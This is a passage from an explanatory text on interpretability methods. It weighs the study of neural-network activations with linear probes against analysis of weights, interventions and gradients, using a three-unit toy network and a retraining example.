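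The researchers conclude that the model represents roughly which way the person is facing but fails to connect this with the right object. The interventions support only part of this explanation, by showing that certain heads influence the answer. They did not change the facing direction that the probes read, so the model may get its answers in another way. Retraining only 32 heads raised accuracy from 49% to 79%, which fits the explanation, but retraining the whole model raised it to 96%.

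### Activations without weights

The three-unit example also illustrates a broader objection to studying activations on their own. A linear probe can read any property of x from r₀, r₁ and r₂, because the four activation vectors do not lie in one plane. We therefore can't tell from the table of activations that x² is the quantity that matters. We can tell only from the output weights, (1, 2, 2). A large network that computes thousands of functions, each with several units, would make many other properties readable as by-products, and some of them would look meaningful.

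The data can cause the same confusion. Suppose a network receives two numbers that always lie on a complicated curve, but handles each number separately. Its activations will also lie on a curve, and a researcher might study that curve's shape at length even though the network doesn't use it.

Defenders of activation-based methods reply that a layer's activations are a sensible place to start because they contain all the information about the input that later layers receive, and that researchers can use interventions afterwards to rule out by-products. They add that researchers cannot tell what A and B are from the weights of a classifier that separates them, and need the inputs for that. They also argue that a description in human terms can be useful even if the network divides the information differently. Critics answer that raw neurons also contain all the information, so the same argument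 would justify studying them just as well. They also say that if a researcher needs the later computation to find the right features, the activations were not enough.

Whether a high probe score is enough depends on what the probe is for. A probe that monitors for harmful requests only has to predict well on the requests it receives, so it can use a by-product of the network's computation as long as that by-product keeps predicting harm. To explain how the network reaches its answer, researchers have to examine the weights or intervene on the network.

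Some methods combine the two kinds of information, for example by analysing how the output's gradient varies across inputs. In the three-unit network, the gradient with respect to the units is (1, 2, 2) for every x, so the gradient at any one input gives the direction that affects the output. In a deeper network, the gradient changes from input to input and can be zero where the output is flat, as it is for the grating unit when the bar cell's input is a full grating.
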